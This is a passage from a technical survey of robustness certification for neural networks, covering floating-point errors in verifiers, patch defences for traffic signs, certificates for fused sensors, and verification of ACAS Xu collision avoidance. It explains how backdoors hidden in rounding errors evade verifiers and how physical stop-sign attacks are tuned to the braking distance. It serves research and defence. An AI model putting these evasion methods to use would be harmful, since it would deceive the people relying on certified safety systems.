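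An attacker can exploit this. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, describes how Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) planted backdoors that respond to the environment the network runs in rather than to its input. Such a network might behave normally with one order of summation or number format and change its classifications with another. Tests on the developer's machine could miss this if the deployed machine is different. Murray concludes that a mismatch between the assumed and the actual arithmetic undermines any verifier.

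### Early attacks on verifiers

The first systematic attacks were on MIPVerify, a complete verifier that passes the whole problem to a mixed-integer solver. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) left the network unchanged and altered its input. They dimmed a photograph or a handwritten digit until MIPVerify barely certified it, then used the verifier to find the image in the perturbation set that was closest to being misclassified. They made random changes of about one part in five million to that image until the running network misclassified it.

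The search covered 32 images from each of two datasets and five ways of computing convolutions in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library. It succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases, and 32 of those successes came from Winograd convolution, a fast method with larger rounding errors. A certificate could therefore hold for one setting of the library and fail for another.

Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, exploited the rounding inside the solver instead. They built a small network in which very large numbers cancel, much as in the sum above. The running network added them in an order that kept the small remainder, while the solver lost it. MIPVerify therefore missed an existing counterexample with each of three solvers. When they attached the small network to an ordinary digit classifier, it became a backdoor that verification missed. Adding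 a little random noise to the weights stopped this attack, but Zombori and colleagues expect others to be possible.

### False certificates from a verified certifier

Both attacks targeted a complete verifier, which has no safety margin. Lipschitz certificates are more conservative, because they use one upper bound on the network's sensitivity for all inputs. This extra margin could plausibly absorb the rounding errors, and Murray tested this on a certifier that Tobler, Syeda and Murray had published in 2025. The certifier calculates with exact fractions, and its code has a machine-checked proof of correctness.

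The certifier still issued false certificates. For each of three image classifiers in each of three number formats, Murray found 30 pairs of inputs in which the second input was within the radius certified for the first, but the running network classified the two differently. A separate check in exact arithmetic confirmed every pair. The correctness proof had no error, but it assumed that the network computes with real numbers, which the running network does not do. The radii were far too small to matter in practice for float32, but shorter formats allowed larger ones.

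Murray then tampered with the three networks so that they add a very large constant to the input of every ReLU in the last hidden layer and subtract its effect at the output. The tampered networks have no other added constants. Over the real numbers the large constant cancels out, although the networks don't compute the same function as the originals, partly because those ReLUs no longer cut off negative values. The certifier's Lipschitz constants stay the same because they depend only on the weights. But float32 numbers just below a million are a sixteenth apart, so rounding loses the finer differences between neurons. This time the false certificates were at the radii normally used for these datasets, such as an l2 distance of 0.3 for handwritten digits. Murray found counterexamples for 24, 204 and 370 certified test images on the three networks. All the counterexamples were 8-bit images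 that a camera or scanner could have saved.

### A certificate that allows for rounding

Murray's own certifier subtracts an allowance for rounding from the margin. Let m be the margin that the running network computes at x, ε the radius, and L a limit on how fast the exact margin can change. (Because L refers directly to the margin, the √2 from the previous section doesn't appear.) The usual condition is m > Lε. The new one is

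m − Lε − E₁ − E₂ > 0.

E₁ is the largest possible rounding error in the margin at x, and E₂ is the largest anywhere in the ball around x. The Lipschitz inequality holds only for the exact network, so the argument must go from the computed margin at x to the exact margin at x, then to the exact margin at a changed input x′, and finally to the computed margin at x′. If m is 0.5 and Lε is 0.3, the usual check passes by 0.2. The input is still certified if E₁ and E₂ are 0.05 each, which leaves 0.1, but not if they are 0.12 each, because their sum of 0.24 exceeds 0.2.

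The certifier computes the allowances layer by layer. If D is the limit on the error coming into a layer, the limit on the error going out has the form

αD + β,

where α is roughly the most that the layer can stretch a change, and β is the new error from the layer's own rounding. The new error grows with the size of the numbers and the length of the sums. Relative to the total size of the products, the error in a sum of n products is at most (1 + u)ⁿ − 1, where u is 2⁻²⁴ for float32 and 2⁻¹¹ for float16. This holds for any order of addition. A colour image from CIFAR-10 has 3,072 values, so the limit for the first layer is about 0.02% in float32 and about 350% in float16. The certifier also has to check that no number in the calculation can exceed the largest one that the format can represent.

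These are worst cases. Before deploying a network, developers can tighten the allowances by running it in float64 as well, measuring how far the float32 result at x differs from the float64 result, and using the measured size of the numbers in each layer. The certificate is still a proof because the certifier adds a bound on the much smaller error of the float64 run.

The table gives Murray's results for float32. Besides the three image classifiers, they cover HIGGS (particle-physics measurements) and two versions of EMNIST (handwritten characters). The last three columns give certified accuracy, first assuming real arithmetic, then with worst-case allowances, then with measurements.

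| Dataset | l2 radius | Accuracy on unaltered inputs | Real arithmetic assumed | Worst-case rounding | With measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.3 | 98.4% | 95.4% | 95.2% | 95.3% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 0.25 | 89.1% | 79.5% | 78.5% | 79.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 57.7% | 36.0% | 17.0% | 27.5% |
| HIGGS | 0.1 | 71.9% | 62.7% | 59.1% | 62.0% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 0.3 | 83.1% | 75.4% | 74.5% | 75.0% |
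| EMNIST, 47 classes | 0.3 | 83.6% | 71.3% | 68.3% | 70.1% |

On five of the six datasets, making the certificate sound for the running program lowers certified accuracy by less than four percentage points in the worst-case version, and by at most about one with the measurements. CIFAR-10 loses more than half of its certified accuracy in the worst-case version. Rounding errors grow with the length of the input vector, while the margin that the certificate protects grows with the radius. On CIFAR-10, the vector's length is about 207 times the radius, compared with 35 times for the 62-class EMNIST network. That network has the same hidden layers and loses less than a point, so network size does not explain the difference. On average, the allowance for rounding on CIFAR-10 is slightly larger than Lε, the allowance for the attacker.

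Other methods lose more certified accuracy to achieve the same soundness. Murray compared the certifier with GPUPoly, a verifier that uses linear bounds, after modifying GPUPoly to account for float32 rounding, though somewhat too leniently. GPUPoly's certified accuracy fell from 41.3% to 3.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 54.5% to 0.7% on the 47-class EMNIST, even though its task was easier because it covered a smaller set of perturbations. GPUPoly adds a rounding term for every product, and these terms build up with both the depth and the width of the network. Murray's certifier is also fast, taking 2 to 16 milliseconds per input on a laptop after seconds to minutes of preparation for each network.

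Both programs lose nothing in float64, but neither can certify any input in float16. The float16 failure is a serious limitation because much modern hardware gets its speed from short formats. Murray's theory doesn't yet cover accelerators that multiply in float16 and add in float32, which would have smaller errors.

The proofs behind the certifier are machine-checked, but its roughly 2,000 lines of Python are not. The guarantee also assumes that extremely small float32 numbers are not replaced with zero. Murray found that TensorFlow, another common machine-learning library, does replace them and has no supported way to turn this off, so the experiments used a different library. An appendix extends the theory to TensorFlow's behaviour with slightly larger allowances, but without a machine-checked proof.

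### Honest developers and untrusted suppliers

For a developer who trained the network and runs it in float32 or float64, rounding is probably a minor problem. On MNIST, the worst-case allowances for rounding remove the certificates of 23 correctly classified images out of 10,000, and the measured allowances remove 9. The removed certificates are unproven, but nobody has shown that they are false. Murray ran strong attacks on the float32 version of the CIFAR-10 network. The published percentages imply that the attacks overturned at most a handful of the 4,612 certificates that assume real arithmetic, and possibly none.

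Manino and colleagues translated benchmarks of small control networks from the annual verification competition into C and checked whether known counterexamples still worked in the running code. For 206 of 208 false properties, at least one did. This evidence is indirect because it tests counterexamples rather than proofs, but it suggests that f and r seldom disagree about a property on ordinary networks.

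Rounding matters even less when the output is a number with a tolerance. In float32, the rounding error in a sum of 128 products is at most about eight millionths of the sum of their absolute values. A half-metre tolerance on the taxiing aircraft's position estimate would normally be large enough to cover that error.

An attacker who can choose the input can still look for the rare cases, as Jia and Rinard did. The attacker gains little against an ordinary float32 network. The result is a certified picture with a misclassified neighbour almost exactly at the edge of the certified ball, and that picture could not have been certified at a slightly larger radius anyway. Jia and Rinard reject the workaround of verifying a radius of 0.1 and promising only 0.09999, because nothing guarantees that the error is smaller than the difference.

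Their objection matters most when the network comes from someone else. A supplier who controls the weights can make the rounding errors as large as the attack requires, and the tampered networks of Murray and of Zombori and colleagues show that ordinary verification may not detect this. A real-arithmetic certificate therefore doesn't protect the buyer. Murray's certifier rejected every known false certificate, and on the tampered networks it certified nothing at the standard radii. A buyer can't tell from a failure to certify whether the supplier was malicious or the network merely has large numbers in it, but either is a good reason to refuse the network.

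### Remedies and what they cost

Fixed-point arithmetic avoids the problem by representing every number as a whole multiple of a fixed step, such as 1/256, so the machine can add whole numbers. The sum is then the same in every order, as long as no number grows too large for its storage. With 64-bit whole numbers, for example, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ is 1 whatever the order of the terms.

Jia and Rinard describe a version that still works on floating-point hardware. It restricts the weights and the values between layers to coarse grids, so that the exact result of each sum is a multiple of some step. If that step is 0.001 and the machine's error is never more than 0.0004, rounding to the nearest multiple recovers the exact result. The extreme case is a binarised network, whose weights and activations take only two values. Sound and complete verifiers exist for such networks.

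A network on a coarse grid, however, is a different network from the original. Its accuracy may be lower, and the original's certificate doesn't apply to it, so the developer has to verify the fixed-point version directly. Jia and Rinard noted in 2020 that researchers had studied robust training and verification much less for such networks than for ordinary ones.

A less drastic option is to fix the order of operations, so that the program gives the same answer every time. This helps with testing and with investigating failures. But the repeated answer still contains rounding errors, so the verifier has to model the same order and number format. The developer also has to give up optimisations such as Winograd convolution, or redo the analysis for each of them. *TAO* mentions libraries of reproducible operations and describes the loss of speed and the engineering effort as non-trivial. An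 allowance like Murray's avoids the need for a fixed order but loses some certificates.

The most direct remedy is to verify the program that runs. Software verifiers can analyse C code with the number formats it actually uses, and a network written in C is a long program with many multiplications. Manino and colleagues tried eight of these tools on 912 problems, from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters, and allowed 15 minutes of processor time for each. On average, the tools gave a correct answer for 11% of the problems and a wrong one for 3%, so about one in five of the answers they gave was wrong. They could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time.

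Part of the difficulty is that C leaves the exact results of functions such as tanh to the library. Manino and colleagues supplied explicit code for these functions, but this hardly helped. The tools have improved unevenly since 2018. Even a successful proof about the C code would not cover the compiler, which translates the code into machine instructions and may reorder the arithmetic if its settings allow. A developer who wants the proof to cover the compiled program has to forbid such reordering and either trust the compiler or use one proved correct.

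## Vehicle perception: preprocessing, detectors, fused sensors and a planner

When a self-driving car approaches a stop sign, its camera image passes through several programs before the car brakes. The first resizes the image and rescales its brightness. A detector then draws boxes around objects and labels them, and in some systems a second network reads each sign. A tracker links the boxes from successive frames, so the car doesn't lose a sign when the detector misses it once. Fusion combines the camera's results with those from lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. Finally, a planner chooses the speed and the path.

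A certificate for one of the networks applies to that network's numerical inputs, so an engineer first has to work out which changes at the camera the certificate covers.

### From the network back to the camera

Suppose a sign classifier has a certified l2 radius of 0.5, and the preprocessing can increase the distance between two images by a factor of up to 3. A change of size r at the camera can become a change of 3r at the classifier, so the certificate covers camera changes only up to 0.5/3, or about 0.17. When preprocessing has several steps, their factors multiply. If three steps can each double the distance, the same certificate covers camera changes only up to 0.5/8 = 0.0625.

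Ordinary preprocessing changes distances by factors of this size. Many programs subtract the average brightness and divide by the standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 0.25, every difference grows fourfold. Shrinking an image by averaging each 2-by-2 block of pixels at least halves the l2 distance, so a radius of 0.5 on the small image covers at least 1 at the camera. The l∞ distance may not fall at all, because all four pixels in a block can change by the same amount.

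Multiplying the factors is safe but often pessimistic. Suppose one step triples differences in the red channel and divides those in the blue channel by three, and the next step does the reverse. Each step has a factor of 3, so the product is 9, but together they leave every difference unchanged. A verifier that analyses the preprocessing and the network as one program can avoid this overestimate.

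Some steps have no finite factor. A camera rounds brightness to one of 256 levels, and a tiny change in the light can push a value over to the next level. In a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, this can add up to 388/255, or about 1.5, to the l2 distance between two images. The largest ImageNet radius in the earlier table is 1. (The worst case is unlikely, and it doesn't concern an attacker who edits the stored image.)

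Cropping is a bigger problem in practice. The sign classifier receives the region the detector boxes, and if the box moves by one pixel, every edge in the crop moves with it. In the earlier calculation, the l2 distance for a single sharp edge was about 26. The classifier's certificate is useless unless someone also proves that the box doesn't move, or certifies the classifier for shifted crops.

### Stickers on traffic signs

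The usual l2 and l∞ certificates don't cover stickers. The PatchCleanser defence (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) gives a guarantee for any sticker up to a stated size, whatever is printed on it. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) applied it to German road signs in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*.

Their smaller network takes images of 32 by 32 pixels, and the sticker may cover any square of 5 by 5. The defence uses 36 black masks of 9 by 9 pixels, placed on a grid with a spacing of 5 pixels, so that at least one mask completely hides the sticker wherever it is. The program classifies the image once under each mask. If all 36 answers agree, it outputs that answer. If they don't, the program takes each mask whose answer differs from the majority and adds a second mask in every possible position. If a minority answer stays the same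 under every second mask, the program outputs it. Otherwise, it outputs the majority answer.

An image gets a certificate if the network classifies the clean version correctly under every pair of masks, including each mask paired with itself, which takes 666 classifications. This is enough because at least one mask, C, hides the sticker. Under C, the clean and altered images are identical, so the network's answer is right and stays right under any second mask. If another mask gives a wrong answer, adding C corrects it, so a wrong minority answer cannot stay the same under every second mask. If the majority answer is wrong, the right answer under C is in the minority, stays the same under every second mask, and becomes the output.

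With ordinary training, the defence certified 1.7% of the test images for this network and 4.8% for a larger one, ResNet-50. The masks hide the digits, and under one of the four central masks the smaller network got 50% to 59% of the signs wrong. The defence certified none of its predictions on the 651 speed-limit signs in the test. Saxena and colleagues therefore trained both networks on images covered by pairs of masks, which raised certified accuracy to 53.5% for the smaller network and 60.0% for ResNet-50. With the defence running, ResNet-50's accuracy on unaltered signs fell from 96.1% to 93.7%.

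They also attacked the networks with stickers designed against the undefended versions. ResNet-50 with the new training and the defence classified 85.7% of the attacked signs correctly. With ordinary training, the defence lowered accuracy slightly, from 76.6% to 74.6%. The experiments used 2,000 test images, one training run per setting and only digital stickers.

The guarantee depends on how earlier stages of the pipeline crop and resize the image. Five pixels out of 32 correspond to a sticker about 12 centimetres wide if the crop exactly frames a sign 75 centimetres across. A tighter crop makes the same sticker a larger share of the image. A sticker 15 pixels wide in a crop of 100 pixels shrinks to 4.8 pixels but can overlap six pixels of the resized image, so masks designed for five could leave a strip of it visible. The designer would then need masks of 10 by 10 pixels at the same spacing,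 which hide more of the sign.

Someone also has to estimate the maximum sticker size. *PatchDEMUX* (2025), which extends the method to images with several labels, needs this estimate to construct its masks. *CertMask* (2025) reduces the computation for certification so that it grows only in proportion to the number of masks, but leaves unknown sticker sizes and video to future work.

A moving car also has no clean image to check. It can run the 666 classifications on the image that arrives, and if they all agree, the defence would have given the same output for the clean image. But an effective sticker usually changes the classification under some pair of masks, so this check tends to fail when it is needed. *MRCert* (2026) presents a masking defence that can certify an image that already has a sticker on it.

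All this assumes that the detector has found the sign. *ObjectSeeker* (2022) protects that step against stickers that make objects disappear. For each of several vertical and horizontal lines across the image, it blacks out one side and runs an ordinary detector on the rest. Some of these masks remove the whole sticker, whatever its shape, so the detector can still find an object from its visible part. A second step removes duplicate boxes around the same object. The certificate applies to particular objects, and a box drawn around the visible part of a car may not accurately show where the whole car is.

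### Two sensors are not two independent chances

Cars carry lidar as well as cameras partly because one sensor may work when the other fails. If each fails on at most 1% of occasions and the failures are independent, both fail on at most 0.01%. Without independence, the bound is still 1%, because both may fail on the same occasions. Dense fog may defeat both, and an attacker can look for other conditions that do. Huang and colleagues, discussed next, cite physical attacks that fool camera and lidar at once.

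Certificates on separate channels also can't be assumed to be independent. If each of two channels has a certificate on 70% of inputs, both have one on at least 70 + 70 − 100 = 40% of inputs and at most 70%. Independence would give 49%, but the certificates don't imply it. If the system needs both channels to be right, only 40% of inputs are therefore sure to be covered. If one certified channel is enough, and the fusion program can identify which one it is, at least 70% are covered.

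In *COMMIT*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) certified detectors that fuse camera and lidar data. The detector has to find the car in front when that car is turned by up to 30° either way, or is anywhere from 10 to 15 metres away. Turning the car changes far more pixels and laser points than a norm ball allows, but the angle alone describes the whole change. Huang and Li's team therefore divided the 60° range into 600 steps of 0.1°.

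At each step, the program adds random noise to the image and the laser points, runs the detector 1,000 times, and looks at the spread of its confidence that a car is there. The deployed detector reports the median of such noisy runs. Let M be the largest l2 distance between the image at any angle and the image at the nearest grid angle, and N the same for the laser points. With noise of standard deviation σ on the image and τ on the points, the smoothing argument for a single image extends to both sensors. The median at any angle is at least as high as the lowest value, across the grid angles, of the percentile

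Φ(−√(M²/σ² + N²/τ²)).

If M/σ is 0.4 and N/τ is 0.3, the square root is 0.5 and the percentile is about the 31st. So if 69% of the noisy runs at every grid angle give a confidence above 0.8, the median is above 0.8 at every angle in between.

The certificates hold with 95% confidence. They rely on an assumption, which Huang and colleagues tested but did not prove, that no angle within a tiny step changes the image or the points by more than the difference between the two ends of the step. The 62 scenes for each type of movement all come from one town in the CARLA driving simulator, and the images are only 64 by 87 pixels.

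The table gives the share of scenes with a certificate. "Detected" means the confidence stays above 0.8. "Located" means the predicted box and the true one always share more than half their combined volume.

| Detector | Sensors | Detected, ±20° | Located, ±20° | Detected, ±30° | Located, ±30° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon | camera | 75.8% | 0% | 75.8% | 0% |
| SECOND | lidar | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
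| CLOCs | both | 50.0% | 69.4% | 50.0% | 53.2% |
| FocalsConv | both | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

FocalsConv provably reports a car in every scene, but it has no certificate for the car's position in any scene. At 15° and beyond, the detector itself is at fault rather than the proof, since a search found an angle in every scene at which the box was wrong. A planner needs both detection and position to be reliable. For CLOCs at ±30°, the certification rates of 50.0% and 53.2% guarantee that both certificates hold together in only 3.2% of scenes (50.0 + 53.2 − 100), although the true overlap could be as high as 50%. Adding a second sensor does not always help, since the camera-only detector has more detection certificates than CLOCs.

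Even a guarantee that an object is "located" is weak. For a car 4.5 metres long, a box with the right size and direction can be 1.5 metres too far forward before its intersection over union with the true box falls to 0.5. At a distance of 10 metres, that error may decide whether the planner brakes in time.

### Detector failures that the car survives

A failed detection doesn't necessarily cause an accident. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested this for stop signs. They printed signs with published attack patterns, filmed them from 45 to 4 metres away, and measured how often four detectors missed them at each distance. They then dropped detections at these rates in a driving simulator with a tracker, planner and controller.

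The most successful attack made its detector miss the sign an average of 71.2% of the time across the distances. Yet none of the attacks made the car run a stop sign in ten runs at each of 25, 30 and 35 miles per hour. The detectors still found the sign often enough at close range that the tracker was tracking it before the car reached its braking distance.

The 71.2% is also less impressive than it looks, because the same detector, YOLO v2, missed even an unaltered sign about 66% of the time when its published detection rates are averaged in the same way. It never detected the unaltered sign beyond 20 metres.

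Wang and colleagues then designed attacks that account for the whole car. They optimised the pattern for distances between the farthest point at which the detector can find a sign and the braking distance. This raised the rate of stop-sign violations by about 70 percentage points on average. Against YOLO v5 at 35 miles per hour, violations rose from 0% to 100% of runs, while the detector's overall miss rate rose only from 41.0% to 62.3%.

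The settings of the other components also affect whether an attack causes a violation. At 35 miles per hour, a car needs about 20 metres to stop if it brakes at 6 metres per second squared, and about 36 metres if it brakes at 3.4. Under the original attack, YOLO v5 missed the sign in 12% of frames between 20 and 25 metres and in all frames between 35 and 40. With the gentler braking and a tracker that drops a sign after five missed frames, that attack caused violations in half the runs. When the target was a pedestrian in a specially printed T-shirt, the original attack caused collisions in about 47% of runs.

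Certified accuracy is an average over test images and is therefore a poor predictor of what the car does. If 80% of the images have certificates, it matters a great deal whether the other 20% are spread over the whole approach or bunched just before the braking point.

Commercial systems hold on to signs even longer. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) found that many of them keep a detected sign until the car has passed its position. To hide a sign, an attack then has to succeed at every moment at which the system could detect it. If it succeeds with a probability of 90% in each of 20 frames, and the frames are independent, the chance of hiding the sign throughout is only 12%. But the same memory makes false signs more dangerous. A detector that reports a non-existent sign in 1% of frames has an 18% chance of doing so at least once in 20, and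 the car then keeps it. (Neighbouring frames look alike, so real failures will cluster more than this.)

Other perception errors do affect braking. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) studied cars that share perception data with one another. An attacker sends false data that shifts the apparent position of another vehicle. In simulation, making a car in the next lane appear in the victim's lane caused needless braking in 9 of 12 runs and halved the victim's speed within a second. Making a stopped car appear to be outside the victim's lane delayed braking in 4 of 10 runs. In the worst of these, the victim was still driving at 22 kilometres per hour a tenth of a second before the collision. A tracker offers little protection against this attack, because the false vehicle appears in consecutive frames and moves plausibly.

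Researchers who test whole driving systems also use different measures from certified accuracy. *AD²* (2026), which tests attacks on such systems in simulation, uses a driving score. There is no formula for converting a certified radius into this score, which is the percentage of the route completed multiplied by a penalty factor for each offence. The factor is 0.7 for running a red light and 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, so a car that finishes the route but runs one red light scores 70.

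### Faults that spread between stages

In *SETA*, Chowdhury and D'Souza (2026) examined a rail-inspection system in which one detector looks for signals, signs and other objects along the track. When it labels something as a speed sign, it activates a separate classifier, one of five, that reads the limit. A certificate for the speed-sign classifier is no use in a frame where the detector misses the sign, because the classifier never runs.

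Chowdhury and D'Souza traced faults through this system without labelled data. They added simulated fog, snow, blur and noise to railway pictures and compared each component's output with its output on the original picture. The detector passed if it reported no new objects, the remaining boxes overlapped the original ones by more than 90%, and their labels stayed the same. A classifier passed if its label stayed the same. For each component, they counted how often it deviated in the runs where the system as a whole failed the checks, and turned the counts into scores.

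Of the three components reported, the detector had the highest score under all ten disturbances. In fog it scored 0.45, against 0.30 for the speed-sign classifier and 0.10 for the main-signal classifier. Only the order of the scores is safe to use, because they should add up to 1 for each disturbance, but their sums range from 0.10 to 1.05.

The method can also assign a fault to the wrong component. The detector can lose objects and still pass its check, but a classifier gets a fault whenever it ran on the original picture and not on the altered one. If the detector misses a speed sign in a failed run, the fault can therefore go to the classifier that would have read the sign. Chowdhury and D'Souza warn that the scores show correlation, not causation.

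*Safety-Aware Cascaded Inference for Crop Damage Assessment with Controlled Error Trade-offs* (Hagbe, Gounou and Zimé, 2026) describes an insurance system for maize farmers in Kenya that has the same structure. A first network passes photographs of apparently damaged crops to a second, which identifies the damage. The first finds 97.4% of the damaged plots, so even a perfect second network would leave 2.6% undiagnosed. The second network's results remained stable when the first received degraded images, but only because the test gave the second network clean images, whereas a farmer's blurred photograph would reach both.

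### Disturbances in combination

Certificates usually cover one kind of change at a time, but rain, glare and a bumpy road can occur together. The best evidence of how much this can harm performance comes from robotics. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a benchmark that measures robustness but does not certify it, compares 17 control programs for simulated robot arms that pick up and move objects according to written instructions. It covers 42 types of disturbance, of which 22 are present from the start and 20 occur during the task. Disturbances during the task lowered the success rate by 26.5 percentage points on average.

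Combined disturbances lowered success rates much more than single ones did. For five of the programs, the benchmark's developers paired disturbances that each program handled fairly well separately. One of these programs, π0.5, succeeded in 70.0% of runs under the first disturbance of one pair and in 92.5% under the second. If the combination caused failures only where one of the two already did, π0.5 would have succeeded in at least 70.0 + 92.5 − 100 = 62.5% of runs, but it succeeded in 12.5%. The other four programs succeeded in between 9% and 13% of runs on the same pair, and adding a third disturbance to a similar pair made little difference.

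So most of these failures are new ones that neither disturbance causes alone. But the test has eight tasks, and 12.5% is exactly one in eight, so the collapse may be this large because the combination made seven tasks nearly impossible for any current program.

Certificates don't combine either. A proof for rotations up to 10° and another for noise up to an l2 distance of 0.5 don't cover an image that is both rotated and noisy. That takes a proof over the joint set, and the computation required grows quickly. Huang and colleagues used 600 steps for the angle and 500 one-centimetre steps for the distance. A grid of all pairs would have 300,000 cells and, at 1,000 noisy runs per cell, would need 300 million runs for one scene, compared with the 600,000 used for the angle alone.

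### One certificate for several networks and the rules between them

Some of the losses in the chain come from certifying each part separately and then combining worst cases. In *End-to-end Robustness for Sensing-Reasoning Machine Learning Pipelines*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2020) studied systems in which several networks each estimate the probability of one statement, and a reasoning program combines the estimates with logical rules. To certify such a system, they first limit how far each network's probability can move when the image changes by a given amount, then use those limits to bound how far the final answer can move.

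The rules can make the combination more robust than its parts. In one experiment, 25 networks recognised 18 kinds of primate and 7 larger groups, with rules such as "a gorilla is a great ape". When an attacker could change the input of 10% of the networks by an l2 distance of 0.25, 85.0% of the answers were certified and correct, against 53.1% without the rules. With half the networks under attack, the advantage shrank to 60.3% against 52.4%. The experiment did not test attacks on more than half the networks, but a car's networks often read the same camera, so an altered image reaches all of them at once.

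Exact certificates of this kind are hard to compute because the reasoning program must add up the probabilities of all combinations of true and false statements that fit the rules. 25 statements have about 34 million combinations, and 50 have about 10¹⁵. Yang and colleagues proved that checking robustness is in general at least as hard as this counting.

Manginas, Manginas and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification*, applied a faster, approximate method to driving. One network estimates the probability r of a red light and c of a car in front. A second network, which takes the same image, gives the probability b that the car should brake and a that it should accelerate, where a + b = 1. The rule is that the car must brake if there is a red light or a car in front. The probability that the system obeys the rule is

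P = (1 − c)(1 − r)a + b.

A frame counts as robust if P stays above 0.5 for every image in the perturbation set.

This property does not guarantee safe driving. Suppose both networks fail to detect a red light, so that c, r and b are all 0.01 and a is 0.99. Then P is 0.98, and the system almost fully satisfies its rule even though it accelerates through the junction, because the rule compares the chosen action only with the first network's output, not with the actual road.

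To find the lowest value of P exactly, a program may have to try every combination of the highest and lowest probabilities, and the number of combinations doubles with each additional statement. Manginas and colleagues instead exported both networks and the formula as one file and carried intervals through all of it. If c lies between 0.1 and 0.3, r between 0.1 and 0.2, and b between 0.2 and 0.4, this gives a lower bound on P of 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.536, while the true minimum is 0.648. The bound is too low because the method, like interval bounds for a single network, combines values that cannot occur together, here low values of both a and b.

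This looseness in the rules made little difference in a test where the system had to add up five handwritten digits. Intervals certified 76.7% of the sums, and an exact solver for the rules certified 78.3%. With a larger perturbation set, the exact solver could not finish a single example in 72 hours.

The networks lose far more. On frames from dashboard cameras, the method certified 82.6% when every pixel could change by 0.0001, 6.2% at 0.0005 and none at 0.001. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, one grey level is about 0.004, so all of these changes are too small for an 8-bit image to store. The two networks had ordinary training, which leaves interval bounds very wide, and Manginas and colleagues expect certified training and tighter bounds to let the method certify larger changes. Computing time was not the obstacle, since each check took less than a tenth of a second.

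## Aircraft collision avoidance: proved network properties and an unsafe system

The road-scene networks take in thousands of pixel values, and the proofs about them cover only tiny changes. Networks with only five inputs are much easier to analyse. The best-known examples advise an unmanned aircraft when to turn to avoid other traffic, and researchers have proved properties of them for large regions of possible encounters. But when other researchers analysed whole encounters between two aircraft, they found collisions.

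### From a lookup table to 45 networks

ACAS Xu is the unmanned-aircraft version of ACAS X, a family of collision avoidance systems. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) reports that the designers of ACAS Xu produced its logic for horizontal turns by modelling an encounter as a Markov decision process, in which each action changes the situation with known probabilities and bad outcomes are penalised. They then used dynamic programming, which works backwards from the outcomes, to score every possible advisory in every situation.

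Seven variables describe a situation: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the direction to it, its heading relative to the own aircraft's, the two speeds, the time τ until the aircraft lose their vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The system can advise "clear of conflict", which requires no turn, or a weak turn (1.5 degrees per second) or strong turn (3 degrees per second) to either side. Once a second, it looks up the situation and gives the advisory with the best score.

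The full table took up hundreds of gigabytes. The designers thinned it by a factor of 180 to 120 million situations, but it still took up over 2 gigabytes, and older aircraft computers require less than about 120 megabytes. Julian and colleagues therefore trained a 2.4-megabyte neural network to imitate the table. Running this network took 50 times as long as a table lookup, which was too slow for a system that may face 30 intruders at once. So they trained a separate small network for each combination of nine values of τ and five previous advisories. Each of these 45 networks has the other five variables as inputs and the five scores as outputs.

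In 10 million simulated encounters, the first set of small networks led to a near mid-air collision in 1.85 of every 10,000, compared with 1.47 for the table. Changes to the training lowered the networks' rate to 1.45. Julian and colleagues acknowledged that even millions of simulations cannot guarantee correct behaviour in every situation.

These networks are a research prototype, and the operational system uses approved lookup tables (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026, *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*). Boniol and colleagues compared five of the networks with the tables and found that they agreed in 92% to 99% of the situations that need no manoeuvre, but in only 57% to 70% of those that do. Some of the disagreement may come from comparing different versions, because their tables hold almost 450 million situations and the ones that Julian and colleagues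 compressed hold 120 million. Boniol and colleagues also compressed the tables to about 12 megabytes without changing any advisory, which weakens the original case for using networks. But their compressed version leaves out the scores, which the system needs when there are several intruders.

### Ten properties of single networks

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, introduced a verifier that could handle networks ten times as large as earlier tools could, and tried it on the 45 networks. (This is Guy Katz, not the Katz of the taxiing study.)

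Each network has 300 ReLUs, so checking every combination of their two states could take 2³⁰⁰ cases. Reluplex avoids most of them by searching for an input that violates the property, temporarily allowing inconsistent values and then repairing them. For example, suppose a network computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and the question is whether any x between 0 and 1 gives an output of at least 0.5. Reluplex starts with every value at 0, which makes the output too low, so it raises the output to 0.5. To match that sum, it raises the first ReLU's output to 0.5, and then that ReLU's input, x, to 0.5. The second ReLU now receives −0.5 and outputs 0, so all the values are consistent and x = 0.5 is an answer.

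The program found this answer without considering the two states of any ReLU as separate cases, which it does only after repairing the same ReLU five times. If every case ends in a contradiction, no input violates the property.

Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, some on many networks and some on one. In their version, the lowest score marks the best advisory.

| | Property | Networks | Result |
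|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | 45 | proved for 41, no answer for 4 |
| 2 | Same intruder: "clear of conflict" is never the worst advisory | 36 | proved for 1, false for 35 |
| 3 | Intruder close ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | proved for all |
| 4 | Intruder close ahead, flying the same way but slower: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | proved for all |
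| 5 | Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | proved |
| 6 | Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | proved |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | no answer |
| 8 | Large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | false |
| 9 | Intruder nearby after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | proved |
| 10 | Intruder far away after "strong left": "clear of conflict" | 1 | proved |

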